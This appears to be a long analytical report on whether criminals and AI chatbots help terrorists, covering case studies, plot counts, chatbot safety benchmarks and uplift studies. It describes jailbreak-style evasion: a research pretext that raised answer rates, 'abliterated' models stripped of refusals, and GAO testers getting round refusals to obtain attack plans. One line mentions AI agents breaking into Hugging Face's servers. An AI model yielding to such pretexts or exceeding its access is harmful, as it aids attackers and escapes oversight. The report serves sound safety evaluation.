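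Other scholars think real partnerships are uncommon. Chris Dishman, an early writer on the subject, argued that terrorists would rather learn to commit crimes themselves than depend on criminals. Steven Hutchinson and Pat O'Malley agreed, and added that terrorists and criminals have different aims, which makes it hard for them to work together.

Phillips and Schiele (2023), in *Dogs and Cats Living Together*, searched academic work, government reports and news articles for evidence that any of 395 terrorist groups had worked with organised crime between 1998 and 2005. They found it for 50 groups, about one in eight. Their results imply that about 79% of the groups involved in the drug trade also worked with organised crime, compared with 6% of the rest. Deadlier groups were also more likely to cooperate, but it is unclear which came first. Criminals may help groups kill more people, or groups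 that kill more people may need more supplies.

One in eight is probably too low, because groups hide such dealings and Phillips and Schiele treated a lack of evidence as a lack of cooperation. They also defined cooperation as sustained work between organisations, so they might not have counted a small cell that bought a few rifles from a dealer. A network study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, found that terrorists had more connections in the illicit marketplace than almost any type of criminal except drug smugglers. It found no evidence that criminals shunned them because of their ideology. But we cannot tell from a connection between two people what, if anything, passed between them.

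The argument about alliances may also miss the most common link between crime and terrorism. Basra, Neumann and Brunner (2016), in *Criminal Pasts, Terrorist Futures*, compiled profiles of 79 recent European jihadists who had been criminals first. They concluded that gangs and jihadist groups in Europe were recruiting from the same pool of people rather than merging as organisations. Forty-five of the 79 had been in prison before they became extremists, and at least 14 embraced jihadism there. A recruit with a criminal past already has skills and contacts, so the group can get them without allying with a gang.

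Because the researchers selected people with criminal pasts, their sample cannot show how common such pasts are among jihadists. In other samples, German police found that two-thirds of 669 Germans who had left to fight in Syria or Iraq had police records, while a study by the think tank GLOBSEC, reported in The National (2019), found criminal pasts among 30% of 310 extremists in Europe.

Basra and colleagues identified three advantages that former criminals bring: easier access to weapons, practice at avoiding attention, and familiarity with violence. Nearly 30% of the sample had experience with firearms. Only 6% had committed credit-card fraud or identity theft, although the true share is probably higher. Most were local street criminals, and few had the kinds of skill that AI now gives fraudsters and hackers.

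The network that attacked Paris in November 2015 and Brussels the following March relied on a professional forger. False papers helped its members rent cars and safe houses, including a flat where they made explosives. Basra and colleagues found no evidence that the forger knew or cared what these customers were planning. This criminal service clearly helped terrorists carry out a catastrophic attack, which killed 130 people in Paris. But the forger also supplied people traffickers, so the attackers were using an established market and could perhaps have found another seller.

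### The Madrid train bombings

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people and injured more than 1,800, DW reported when the trial ended. Criminals supplied the explosives, so they contributed more directly to this attack than to the one in Paris.

Fernando Reinares, a Spanish terrorism scholar, argues in the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Evidence of al-Qa`ida's Role in the 2004 Madrid Attack* that the plot grew out of an al-Qaeda cell that Spanish police had partly broken up in 2001. He says the plotters recruited about half a dozen ordinary criminals last, for their money and practical help. Some of the evidence comes from unnamed intelligence officers, so al-Qaeda's exact role is open to dispute. But if Reinares has the order right, the plotters wanted a massacre before they recruited the criminals.

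The criminals' leader was Jamal Ahmidan, a drug trafficker. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Madrid Attacks* says he played a crucial part in financing the attack and obtaining the explosives. He had held jihadist views since at least 1996, and they hardened in a Moroccan prison between 2000 and 2003, so he was a criminal who became a terrorist rather than an outside supplier.

The outside supplier was José Emilio Suárez Trashorras, a former miner from Asturias in northern Spain. His brother-in-law had befriended Rafá Zouhier in an Asturian prison, and Zouhier later acted as a go-between. Ahmidan and Suárez Trashorras met at burger restaurants in Madrid in the autumn of 2003. Couriers took the first dynamite to Madrid by bus in January, and at the end of February Ahmidan and two others drove north to collect more.

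Some of the people who helped knew very little. Suárez Trashorras told one courier that he would be carrying hashish. Another knew that the load was illegal and did not rule out explosives. Suárez Trashorras knew he was selling dynamite, and the court convicted him of murder, but neither fact proves that he knew where or when the buyers would attack. The Counter Extremism Project's *Emillio Trashorras* says that he supplied the dynamite in exchange for drugs, but the court could not establish what payment the two sides had discussed at their first meeting.

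The attackers might have got explosives elsewhere. Luisa Barrenechea, a lawyer who covered the trial for openDemocracy, reported that witnesses confirmed the mine's security was lax, so another thief could probably have robbed it. But Ahmidan's party got lost there and had to phone Suárez Trashorras, which suggests that they needed someone with local knowledge. They could also have made their own explosives, as the Paris attackers did, but this would have required more skill and carried a greater risk of accident or discovery. Money was probably easier to replace, since Reinares believes that al-Qaeda's leaders approved the plot and helped with it. The criminals may not have been essential, but they made the attack easier and more likely to succeed.

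They also made it easier to detect. Zouhier was an informer for the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's national police forces. In early 2003 he told his handlers that the brother-in-law had 150 kilograms of explosives for sale. Officers thought the information reliable and obtained a sample, but Zouhier did not tell them about the later dealings with Ahmidan until after the bombings. The police failed to prevent the attack, but they had a chance to do so only because the attackers depended on other people.

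### Nuclear material without a real buyer

Criminals also try to sell material for far worse weapons. Takeshi Ebisawa, a Japanese drug and arms trafficker, received a 20-year sentence in New York in March 2026 (DEA, *Foreign National Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison for Conspiring to Traffic*, 2026). He had offered uranium, and then plutonium, to a supposed Iranian general for nuclear weapons. In return he hoped to get surface-to-air missiles and other arms for an insurgent group in Burma. An American laboratory found uranium, thorium and weapons-grade plutonium in samples that investigators seized in Thailand.

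The general was actually an associate of an undercover agent from the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). According to the Justice Department, the agent agreed to help sell the material only after Ebisawa had asked repeatedly, so Ebisawa may have had difficulty finding a buyer. When investigators provide the buyer, the case proves that someone was willing to sell, but not how many terrorists want to buy. Ebisawa also thought he was dealing with a state, which could do much more with nuclear material than a terrorist group. The laboratory found only "detectable quantities", which is very different from enough for a bomb.

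Would-be attackers sometimes try to buy weapons from someone who is working with the authorities. Kempkey and colleagues describe how Grégoire Moutaux, a French far-right extremist who had planned 15 attacks during the 2016 European football championship, tried to buy rifles, grenade launchers and explosives from a Ukrainian serviceman. The serviceman told Ukraine's security service, which let the sale go ahead under its control and then arrested Moutaux at the Polish border.

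Cases like these can make illegal markets look safer than they are, because the authorities choose which deals to control and publicise. The sale in Asturias became widely known only after 191 people had died. But the controlled deals also show why a terrorist might hesitate to buy from criminals. Nuclear material is harder still to obtain because states guard it. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the US National Academies, which found that a terrorist group could carry out a nuclear attack only with a state's help, or if a state or its controls failed. A criminal middleman is of little use to terrorists until one of those things has happened.

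### Why most criminals avoid mass killing

People who commit crimes for profit usually have good reasons to avoid mass murder. Phillips and Schiele explain that organised criminals want a stable environment in which to make money, and use violence mainly to protect their business. A gang that helped to kill hundreds of people would attract intelligence agencies as well as local police, and could lose everything over one sale. Terrorists also have reasons to keep their distance from criminals, since many claim to serve a religious or political cause and do not want it associated with common crime.

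This reasoning protects the public only if the seller knows what the buyer intends. Amedy Coulibaly, one of the gunmen in the Paris attacks of January 2015, bought weapons from a dealer who did not know he was a terrorist and might have refused the sale if he had. When the dealer saw the news, he went to the police because he expected them to find him anyway. Islamic State understood this, and advised its French-speaking supporters to pose as ordinary robbers when they bought guns.

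Some criminals may also gain from terrorism. Phillips and Schiele cite the argument that it can weaken governments and draw police attention away from organised crime. Ebisawa was willing to sell plutonium for what he thought was a nuclear weapons programme, which may have been easier because any harm would have happened far away and much later. Most profit-seeking criminals, but not all, would probably avoid knowingly helping with a massacre.

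This reasoning is weakest for nihilistic violent extremists. Someone in the Com who hacks for money but hurts people for status may not care about keeping a market stable, and may even welcome the attention a massacre would bring. Such extremists also lack the fear of losing supporters that restrains many terrorists. The hacker and the would-be killer can also be the same person, in which case no sale is needed.

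Experience of violence might also make it easier to kill. In Basra and colleagues' sample, 80% of the 30 people who took part in plots in Europe had committed violent crimes, compared with just over half of the others. Many of these plotters turned to violence within four months of joining a jihadist group. Basra and colleagues say it is hard to prove that earlier violence was the cause, because so many other things influenced each person.

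Extending this to the Com requires a good deal of guesswork. The people in the sample were adults or older teenagers who had mostly committed crimes in person, while much of the Com's abuse happens online. Someone who lacks a reason to avoid mass murder may also lack the desire or the ability to commit it. Most research on the nexus concerns drug gangs, mafias and political or religious terrorists, so it offers little evidence of how often nihilistic extremists would use criminal skills to kill many people. Their motives make such a transfer more plausible, but there is still no evidence that it has led them to carry out a mass-casualty attack.

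### What the cartels learned about drones

Mexican cartels' drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, which shows that violent groups can go from rare experiments with a technology to routine use in about two years. This is a reason not to assume too confidently that terrorists will remain slow to adopt AI.

Reports that cartel members later sought drone training in Ukraine are unconfirmed. In July 2025, *Defense News* reported that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating the claims. If they are true, the cartels already used drones and were trying to improve their skills.

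Kempkey and colleagues think people can learn things in a war zone that they would not learn from a downloaded AI tool, such as how to use a weapon under real conditions and get past an enemy's defences. The cartels' reported interest in Ukraine suggests that even rich and experienced criminals value human instructors.

The case is weak evidence that criminals will equip terrorists, because the cartel members would still have to teach terrorists or become terrorists themselves. The number of attacks also does not measure deaths.

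### From explosives to AI tools

The five questions for testing a claim of convergence give very different answers in these cases.

| Question | Explosives for Madrid | False papers for Paris and Brussels | Ebisawa's nuclear material | Cartel drone training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a capability move? | Yes | Yes | No, the buyer was part of a sting | Reported, not confirmed |
| In which direction? | Criminals to terrorists | Criminals to terrorists | A criminal to a supposed state | A war to criminals |
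| Would the recipient have had it anyway? | Perhaps, with more risk | Probably, from another forger | No real recipient | Partly, since attacks had already multiplied |
| Did it help with killing? | Directly | Indirectly, by hiding the plotters | No | Unknown |
| What would count against the claim? | Proof that the group had another supplier ready | Proof that it could have rented the flats without false papers | More stings that find sellers but no sign of terrorist buyers | No change in attacks after trained members return |

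The Madrid and Paris cases show that criminals have helped terrorists kill on a catastrophic scale. Neves and Klein found AI tools on sale but no buyer who used one to kill, and any claim about AI tools beyond that is inference.

Some of the inference is reasonable. Sellers of AI tools, like the Brussels forger, need not know or care what their customers want. A hacker can meet an extremist online as easily as a drug dealer's friend met a seller of dynamite in a Spanish prison. Software is also easier to pass on than explosives. Suárez Trashorras had to steal every load, whereas a criminal can copy a program for a thousand buyers at almost no cost.

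That last difference also weakens the comparison. The Madrid terrorists needed criminals to get explosives, which were legally restricted and available in few places. The older cases are therefore a better guide to goods that are still scarce, such as access to a well-protected model, than to AI software that anyone can download.

Criminals might also use AI to raise money for an attack. Basra and colleagues found that petty crime helped pay for up to 40% of terrorist plots in Europe. AI-assisted fraud could replace some of the theft and drug dealing. But Basra and colleagues also found that most attacks in Europe did not need large sums.

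The lack of known buyers does not prove that there are none, because investigators can have evidence of a transfer without recognising it. A month before the Paris attacks, Belgian police raided the forger's workshop and found negatives of the attackers' false papers among hundreds of others, but they discovered the connection only after the attacks. A police force investigating AI-assisted fraud today could similarly have an extremist's name in a list of customers and see no reason to investigate it. Comparing the customer lists of criminal AI sellers with the names of people arrested for violent plots would test this fairly directly.

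Even with a match, investigators would have to show that the software had helped with something the attacker could not otherwise have done. In Madrid, the supplier's part in the killing was clear because investigators could trace the dynamite from the mine to the bombs. If a plotter got a plan from an ordinary chatbot and explosives from a thief, criminal misuse of AI would not have contributed to the attack, even though a criminal had.

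## How much chatbots have helped in attack plots so far

Researchers have linked chatbots to more than thirty real plots and attacks, so direct use of AI is much better documented than the use of tools bought from criminals. Most of the evidence is about whether a chatbot gave someone information. Much less of it is about whether the information made a difference, which depends on what the person already knew or could have found with a search engine.

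### Counting the plots

ICCT's October analysis counted at least eleven recent plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America, and it examines twelve violent plots in which someone used a chatbot. ICCT set aside the many extremists who use AI only to make or spread propaganda, and looked for cases where they used AI in operations. In one recent case, police arrested a teenager in Montreal in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack for ideological reasons. The police allege that the teenager used AI in the "potential planning" but have released few details.

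Tech Against Terrorism's July press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), reported a much higher count of more than 30 public cases in which AI had acted as an "operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths.

The two counts differ mainly because they have different rules. ICCT covers only Europe and North America, while Tech Against Terrorism includes cases elsewhere, such as the November 2025 bombing in Delhi. Tech Against Terrorism also counts "mass violence" alongside terrorism and extremism, so a gunman with no ideology can qualify. AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Was Allegedly Consulted About Attack Options* describes a case that would fit only Tech Against Terrorism's list. A 16-year-old allegedly tried to stab an officer at an Israeli police station after asking ChatGPT about possible attacks, and prosecutors charged it as an act of terror.

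Both counts probably miss cases. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, notes that arrests and prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier, and include only cases that reached a criminal charge. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) had already described a sharp rise. But the counts include no comparison with plots that did not involve AI, so they cannot show whether AI made an attack more likely to succeed.

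The figure of 70 deaths counts everyone who died in attacks where AI had some role, whether or not they died because of AI. The total is also small for a discussion of catastrophe, with an average of between two and three deaths per case across 30 cases. At most one of the attacks could have reached the threshold of about fifty deaths. The Delhi attack, which Tech Against Terrorism picked out as an early lethal example, killed about a dozen people.

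### What AI did in individual cases

In January 2025 a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The suspect, Matthew Livelsberger, reportedly used ChatGPT to look up public information about explosives, ammunition and the rules on fireworks, according to the AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Reportedly Referenced During Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Planning*. Livelsberger, a serving special forces soldier, was the only person who died. A search engine could have answered such questions, and a soldier probably needed the answers less than most people would. Livelsberger left political writings, but the FBI said the explosion appeared to be a suicide, so it is also doubtful that this was terrorism.

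The Delhi bombing was clearly terrorism, if investigators are right about who was behind it. Tech Against Terrorism described the suspected ChatGPT user as the "in-house engineer" of a group aligned with al-Qaeda, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). Because the group already had someone in a technical role, who was also learning from YouTube, we can't tell how much ChatGPT added.

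In a French case, a chatbot may have affected someone's motives as well as their plans. Police arrested a 17-year-old in Sarthe, in western France, who had used ChatGPT to research attacks, including explosives. According to an AI-written summary, OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks* (2025), both the teenager and his lawyer said that ChatGPT had influenced his radicalisation. They may be right, but a defendant has a reason to shift some of the blame to a chatbot. Because police arrested him, nobody knows whether the plot would have worked.

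The Canadian school shooting of February 2026 is the clearest example of the difference between using AI before an attack and getting AI's help with it. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people at home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. TAG24's *Happy (and safe) shooting!*, an Agence France-Presse report, says that OpenAI had banned an account linked to Van Rootselaar eight months earlier for activity connected with violence. OpenAI did not tell the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. The family of a badly injured girl is suing the company over that decision.

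The report does not describe ChatGPT helping to plan the shooting or give an ideological motive. On those facts, the case is about a missed warning, which matters a great deal for deciding when AI companies should call the police. It is not evidence that a chatbot made a killer more capable, and the shooting would not count as terrorism without a political or other ideological purpose.

To show that AI caused or enabled an attack, investigators would need to find out what the attacker did with the chatbot's answers. The most useful evidence would be a record of an attacker failing to find information online, getting it from a chatbot and then using it. Chat logs and browser histories could provide that, but the public accounts of these cases are not that detailed.

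ChatGPT was the tool named in the Las Vegas, Delhi, French and Israeli cases, and nothing in the accounts suggests that a criminal supplied access to it. This is what we would expect if terrorists can get help directly. But four cases are too few to rule out transfer from criminals to terrorists, and ICCT set out to describe how AI helps attackers, not to trace where they got it. Investigators may also notice a ChatGPT account more easily than a model that someone rents from a criminal or runs at home.

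### What chatbots answer when researchers ask

Researchers can test chatbots more easily than they can reconstruct plots. The largest test designed specifically for terrorism is Tech Against Terrorism's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports that the July version graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, though some news reports give slightly lower numbers. Four of the models were closed, available only through their developers, and 23 were open-weight. The researchers asked each question once, in English, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal.

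Graders judged that about a third of the responses gave usable help with terrorism, beyond what an ordinary web search would return. ICCT's summary of the benchmark gives this figure as a third of the models, but it is a share of responses. The difference matters because a model can refuse nine requests and answer the tenth, so it can't be counted as simply passing or failing.

The models completely refused 57% of requests. Another 15% of responses began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content, so a count of warnings would have overstated the models' safety. The models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives, but only about a third of those concerning some simpler weapons.

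When the researchers replaced a stated wish to cause harm with a claim to be doing research, and kept the technical content the same, the share of requests the models answered rose from 17% to 42%. A real plotter is unlikely to announce a plan to kill people, so the higher figure is probably a better guide to how often the models would answer one.

LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert* reports safety scores out of 100 for the four best-known chatbots: Claude 98, Gemini 90, ChatGPT 86 and Grok 83. But Tech Against Terrorism tested a paid, more advanced version of Claude and the lightest consumer settings of the others, so the ranking may partly reflect the versions used.

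In October the organisation published a second edition, with 627 requests and 134 ranked models. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 132 of them gave at least some useful information. This measures something different from the July result, though it sounds much worse. With so many requests, a model could refuse almost everything and still be among the 132. CBS News reports that three in five models failed the test, and a single complete answer on a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail.

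An earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN found chatbots more helpful than either edition did. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots about school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, about 75% of responses contained "actionable assistance". ChatGPT, for example, offered campus maps. A chatbot should not give a map to a child asking about school violence, but anyone can get one from a school's website.

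| Test | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, late 2025 | Responses with "actionable assistance" | About 75% |
| Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 | Responses judged more useful than a web search | About a third |
| Tech Against Terrorism, October 2026 | Usable responses to a user who claimed to be a researcher | 16.9% |
| Tech Against Terrorism, October 2026 | Usable responses to a user who claimed to be a terrorist | Just under 2% |
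| Tech Against Terrorism, October 2026 | Models that gave any useful information | 132 of 134 |

Someone could use these figures to argue either that chatbots nearly always help terrorists or that they hardly ever do. The July and October figures can't be compared directly because the two editions used different models and different requests, though the fall between them might partly reflect safer models. For a patient attacker, the average matters less than whether any available model will answer, since trying another one takes very little effort.

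### Models without safeguards

The models with the worst results were open-weight ones altered to stop refusing requests, a change specialists call "abliteration". The two in the July test answered almost every request, and all 13 in the October edition failed. CBS News reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model Meta released in 2024, scored 97 before the change and about 3 afterwards.

These copies are easy to find. In September, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 entries advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism found copies advertised as altered versions of an Alibaba model within a day of the model's release, and ran one on a laptop. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face objects that "abliterated" models, which have been altered to remove refusals, are not necessarily harmful, because ordinary models also refuse legitimate requests. When OpenAI's agents broke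 into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models to investigate, after leading closed models had misclassified its questions as an attack.

Hadley agrees with the sceptics that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get, but sees this as a reason to expect that they will want altered models. An altered model on a private computer meets all three criteria, and it leaves no account for a company to monitor or close.

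There is little sign yet that terrorists are using altered models, though there is a good argument that they might do so next. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using them. Private use is hard to detect, so this finding is only weak evidence that they aren't. Ordinary chatbots may also still give plotters enough of what they want.

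Hadley acknowledges that removing a model's safeguards can also make it less capable, and that the largest open models are too big to run at home. A small model on a laptop may answer every request and still give poor advice. Hadley's main worry is that someone with enough computing power will run a large model without safeguards as an online service, from a country that tolerates it, and let anyone open an account.

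Such a service would also strengthen Neves and Klein's case. If its operators were criminals selling access for profit, they would be supplying something their customers could not easily run themselves.

### Whether the answers were better than a web search

Experts in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, a reprinted DW article, point out that a would-be terrorist can fairly easily find information about bombs and 3D-printed guns elsewhere online. Neves asks in the article whether getting it from AI makes a real difference. This objection applies to most tests of chatbots, because a harmful answer may contain nothing new.

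Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure how much chatbots add to what web searches can find. For each request, an AI agent ran equivalent searches to gather what a competent person could find in a similar time. Graders then compared the results with the chatbot's answer. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about explosives or CBRN weapons that went beyond what the searches had found. Nine of them gave accurate, usable technical instructions, including for explosives.

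Comparing a chatbot's answers with what an agent finds by searching gives better evidence than counting harmful answers, but the result depends heavily on the quality of the searches. If the agent missed a document that a determined person would have found, the benchmark would give the chatbot too much credit. A result of "at least one answer" is also little guide to how often a model beat the searches. CBS News notes that the benchmark does not test whether anyone could use the answers.

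Hadley thinks the objection about web searches doesn't account for the ways a chatbot can encourage someone, correct a misunderstanding or settle a doubt. These small effects may build up over a long conversation. If they do, AI could raise the attempt rate even when every fact it supplies is already public. The idea is plausible, and the French teenager's account is consistent with it, but researchers can't measure the effect by asking a chatbot each question only once.

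### The US government's test

In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It published the results on 18 November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). Posing as ordinary users, investigators sought plans for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties from two of the chatbots, chosen at random, and plans for an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic harm from the other two. The report does not identify which chatbot produced which plan.

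All four chatbots' safeguards reacted, for example by refusing requests, but the investigators got round them. In under 12 hours, each chatbot provided the material for a plan, including a method and a location. GAO then checked what it safely could by visiting sites and consulting experts, and judged the plans largely viable. Kevin Walsh, who directed the work, told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had confirmed the suggested device would detonate (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*).

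This is stronger evidence than a graded answer, because the investigators kept going after a refusal, as a real plotter would, and someone with relevant experience examined the result. But the investigators were professionals, and MeriTalk reports that they built the plans from outside sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots' answers. An angry teenager might have got much less from the same conversations.

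The plans had mistakes too. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* mentions a map with roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have blocked the attackers' view. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* adds that one proposed date did not match any scheduled event. Only the two bomb plans gave exact dates, so this error was apparently in one of them, although Walsh told Cybernews that the chatbots had not hallucinated in the bomb tests. Attackers could have corrected such mistakes by checking the plan, but otherwise might have arrived at an empty building.

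All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that Anthropic's main objection was that GAO had not measured what someone could achieve without a chatbot, so the test could not show uplift. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any advantage in speed was outside its scope. GAO also accepted that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or to compare the chatbots with one another.

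That makes one of GAO's claims hard to support. GAO says in its summary that the information "wasn't new", but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. The hours come from the tests, but the weeks and months are an estimate, because nobody timed a similar team working with a search engine. The estimate may be right, since chatbots organise scattered information well, but how much time they saved is unknown.

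OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators' own. The company reviewed 325 responses and identified three that fell short of its policies. When it gave the same requests to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra refused the ones that had produced those three responses. OpenAI ran this check itself, and repeating old requests does not show how the new model would respond if investigators adapted their approach to it.

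The three responses were less than 1% of the 325, but GAO still got a plan. A person can build one from many individually harmless answers and one or two harmful ones. One company defended its record by saying that about a third of the responses were harmless, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something safer. Walsh pointed out that the investigators still got what they wanted.

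Google pointed out that the tests used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, said it treats paid American accounts, like those GAO used, as lower risk than free or foreign ones. If so, would-be attackers would face stricter checks than the investigators did unless they also used paid American accounts.

Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* argues that how much the result matters depends on the other defences behind the chatbot. For example, an attacker still has to get the materials, and as Walsh told Cybernews, the AI cannot go out and buy them.

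### The scale of the attacks

Apart from the benchmark's questions about CBRN weapons, these plots and tests all involve kinds of attack that were possible before chatbots, using guns, knives, vehicles, drones and homemade bombs. GAO's two bomb plans come closest to a catastrophe. The Oklahoma City bombing showed that a competent attack of the same general kind can kill several times the fifty people that some definitions of catastrophe require, though still far fewer than the thousands in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

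AI could nonetheless make attacks on that scale more common. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that lack of capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motivation has, and that AI is starting to provide the missing capability. GAO's test supports this for planning, since investigators quickly got usable plans from publicly available products. The test provides no evidence about the physical steps that follow, where many attacks fail.

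There are not yet enough real cases to tell whether chatbots have made plots more likely to lead to an attack, or made attacks deadlier. Researchers would have to compare plots that used AI with similar plots that did not, and ICCT's twelve plots are too few for that. If one plot in ten normally leads to an attack, we would expect about one attack from twelve plots. If AI doubled that rate, we would expect two or three, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

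## Whether AI removes the obstacles to chemical and biological attack

The highest death tolls in forecasts of AI-enabled terrorism come from chemical and especially biological weapons. AI companies often group the two together, but they present different obstacles. A chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches, so killing hundreds takes a large quantity and an effective way of spreading it. The same is true of biological weapons that aren't contagious. Infected people would pass on a contagious one, so it could kill far more people than any bomb, but it is harder to make and the attackers could not control whom it killed.

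Terrorists have killed very few people with biological weapons. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh carried out the largest bioterrorist attack in American history. It poisoned 751 people in Oregon and put 45 in hospital, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, but nobody died. Chemical attacks have been deadlier, and the best-known was carried out by a group that had tried biological weapons first.

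### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that expected an apocalyptic war, made the most serious attempt by any terrorist organisation to build both chemical and biological weapons. It had thousands of members, trained scientists, its own laboratories and, by most estimates, hundreds of millions of dollars. Its biological attacks, which began in 1990, caused no confirmed deaths. It then turned to a nerve agent, which killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and left thousands more needing treatment.

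Neither chemical attack killed fifty people, although the Tokyo attack would probably have met California's threshold, which also counts serious injuries. The group had wanted to kill far more people.

Aum Shinrikyo's difficulties were partly organisational. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, made the main decisions and gave important jobs to devoted followers, not always the best qualified ones. The chemical programme had a capable chemist, but the head of the biological programme had been a graduate student in virology, and much of the work was on bacteria. In one release, the group apparently sprayed a harmless vaccine strain. Members also had little practice at producing dangerous substances in quantity, and some accidentally poisoned themselves.

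Secrecy made these weaknesses harder to fix, because members could not consult outside experts. When a Japanese newspaper reported on 1 January 1995 that investigators had found chemical traces near one of Aum's sites, the group hurriedly destroyed much of what it had made. In March, expecting a police raid, it prepared the subway attack in a few days and used impure sarin.

A good chatbot might have caught some of Aum's technical mistakes, and members could have asked it questions without revealing themselves to an outsider. But it could not have given them hands-on practice, made Asahara listen to bad news or kept the police away. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, concluded that a group like Aum would probably find chemical weapons easier to master than biological ones.

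### Skill that people learn by doing

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, gives a more general explanation in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Scientists rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice and by working with others rather than by reading. It includes seeing that something has gone wrong and knowing which step in a written procedure needs special care. Much of it belongs to a team, so it can disappear when the team breaks up. By her account, Soviet scientists needed years to get a weapon into production at a new plant, even though they had the written procedures and brought experienced staff.

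Her argument also explains why secrecy is so damaging. Teams build tacit knowledge by talking about failures, but a clandestine group has to keep its members apart, and more money or better documents do not solve this problem.

The argument would be weaker if much tacit knowledge were unwritten only because nobody had bothered to write it down. An expert can often diagnose a failed experiment from a description or a photograph, and an AI system may be able to do the same. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of practical problem-solving in virology on which a leading model beat 94% of expert virologists. But an AI system's answers cannot supply a person's manual skill or a team's shared experience. Experiments can partly measure how much of the obstacle each kind of tacit knowledge accounts for.

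### Plans and problems on a screen

The first well-known controlled experiment was a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. It found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is out of date. Even for those models, a comparison of so few teams could have detected only a very large effect.

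Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked for Amazon at the time, ran a much larger study of one of the company's models before its release. Their 527 participants planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Those in the chemical and biological groups had taken at least one relevant course but had no degree in the subject. They played the role of a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Some planned with the model from the start. Others used an ordinary search engine, and some of these later revised their plans with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which involved AI.

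The study counted uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring range, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. Neither chemical nor biological plans met this standard. AI improved some practical aspects of revised chemical plans, such as carrying out a step without being caught, but not their science. Only radiological plans met the standard, and Amazon says the model no longer gave material uplift on them after further training and filtering.

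| Plans made with AI | Chemical | Biological | Radiological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 90 | 94 | 78 |
| Rated as expert-level instruction | 69% | 19% | 68% |
| Experts' estimated chance of at least 100 casualties | 11% | 2.6% | 21% |
| Material uplift over a search engine | No | No | Yes |

The experts rated the chemical plans about four times as likely to cause mass casualties as the biological ones. This agrees with Aum's experience, but the percentages look high. An 11% chance for a lone student with $7,500 is hard to reconcile with the record of Aum, which had scientists, laboratories and years to prepare. The figures are more useful for ranking the dangers than for estimating how many people might die. The two negative results are also compatible with a real but smaller benefit, because the standard was so strict.

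Zhang and colleagues, at the company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, found a far larger effect on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. They gave 57 novices eight sets of problems, with or without access to several leading models of 2025. After statistical adjustment, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, making novices about three and a half times as accurate. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it compares odds.

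On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts without it. The experts had at most 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices probably got less from them than they could have. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

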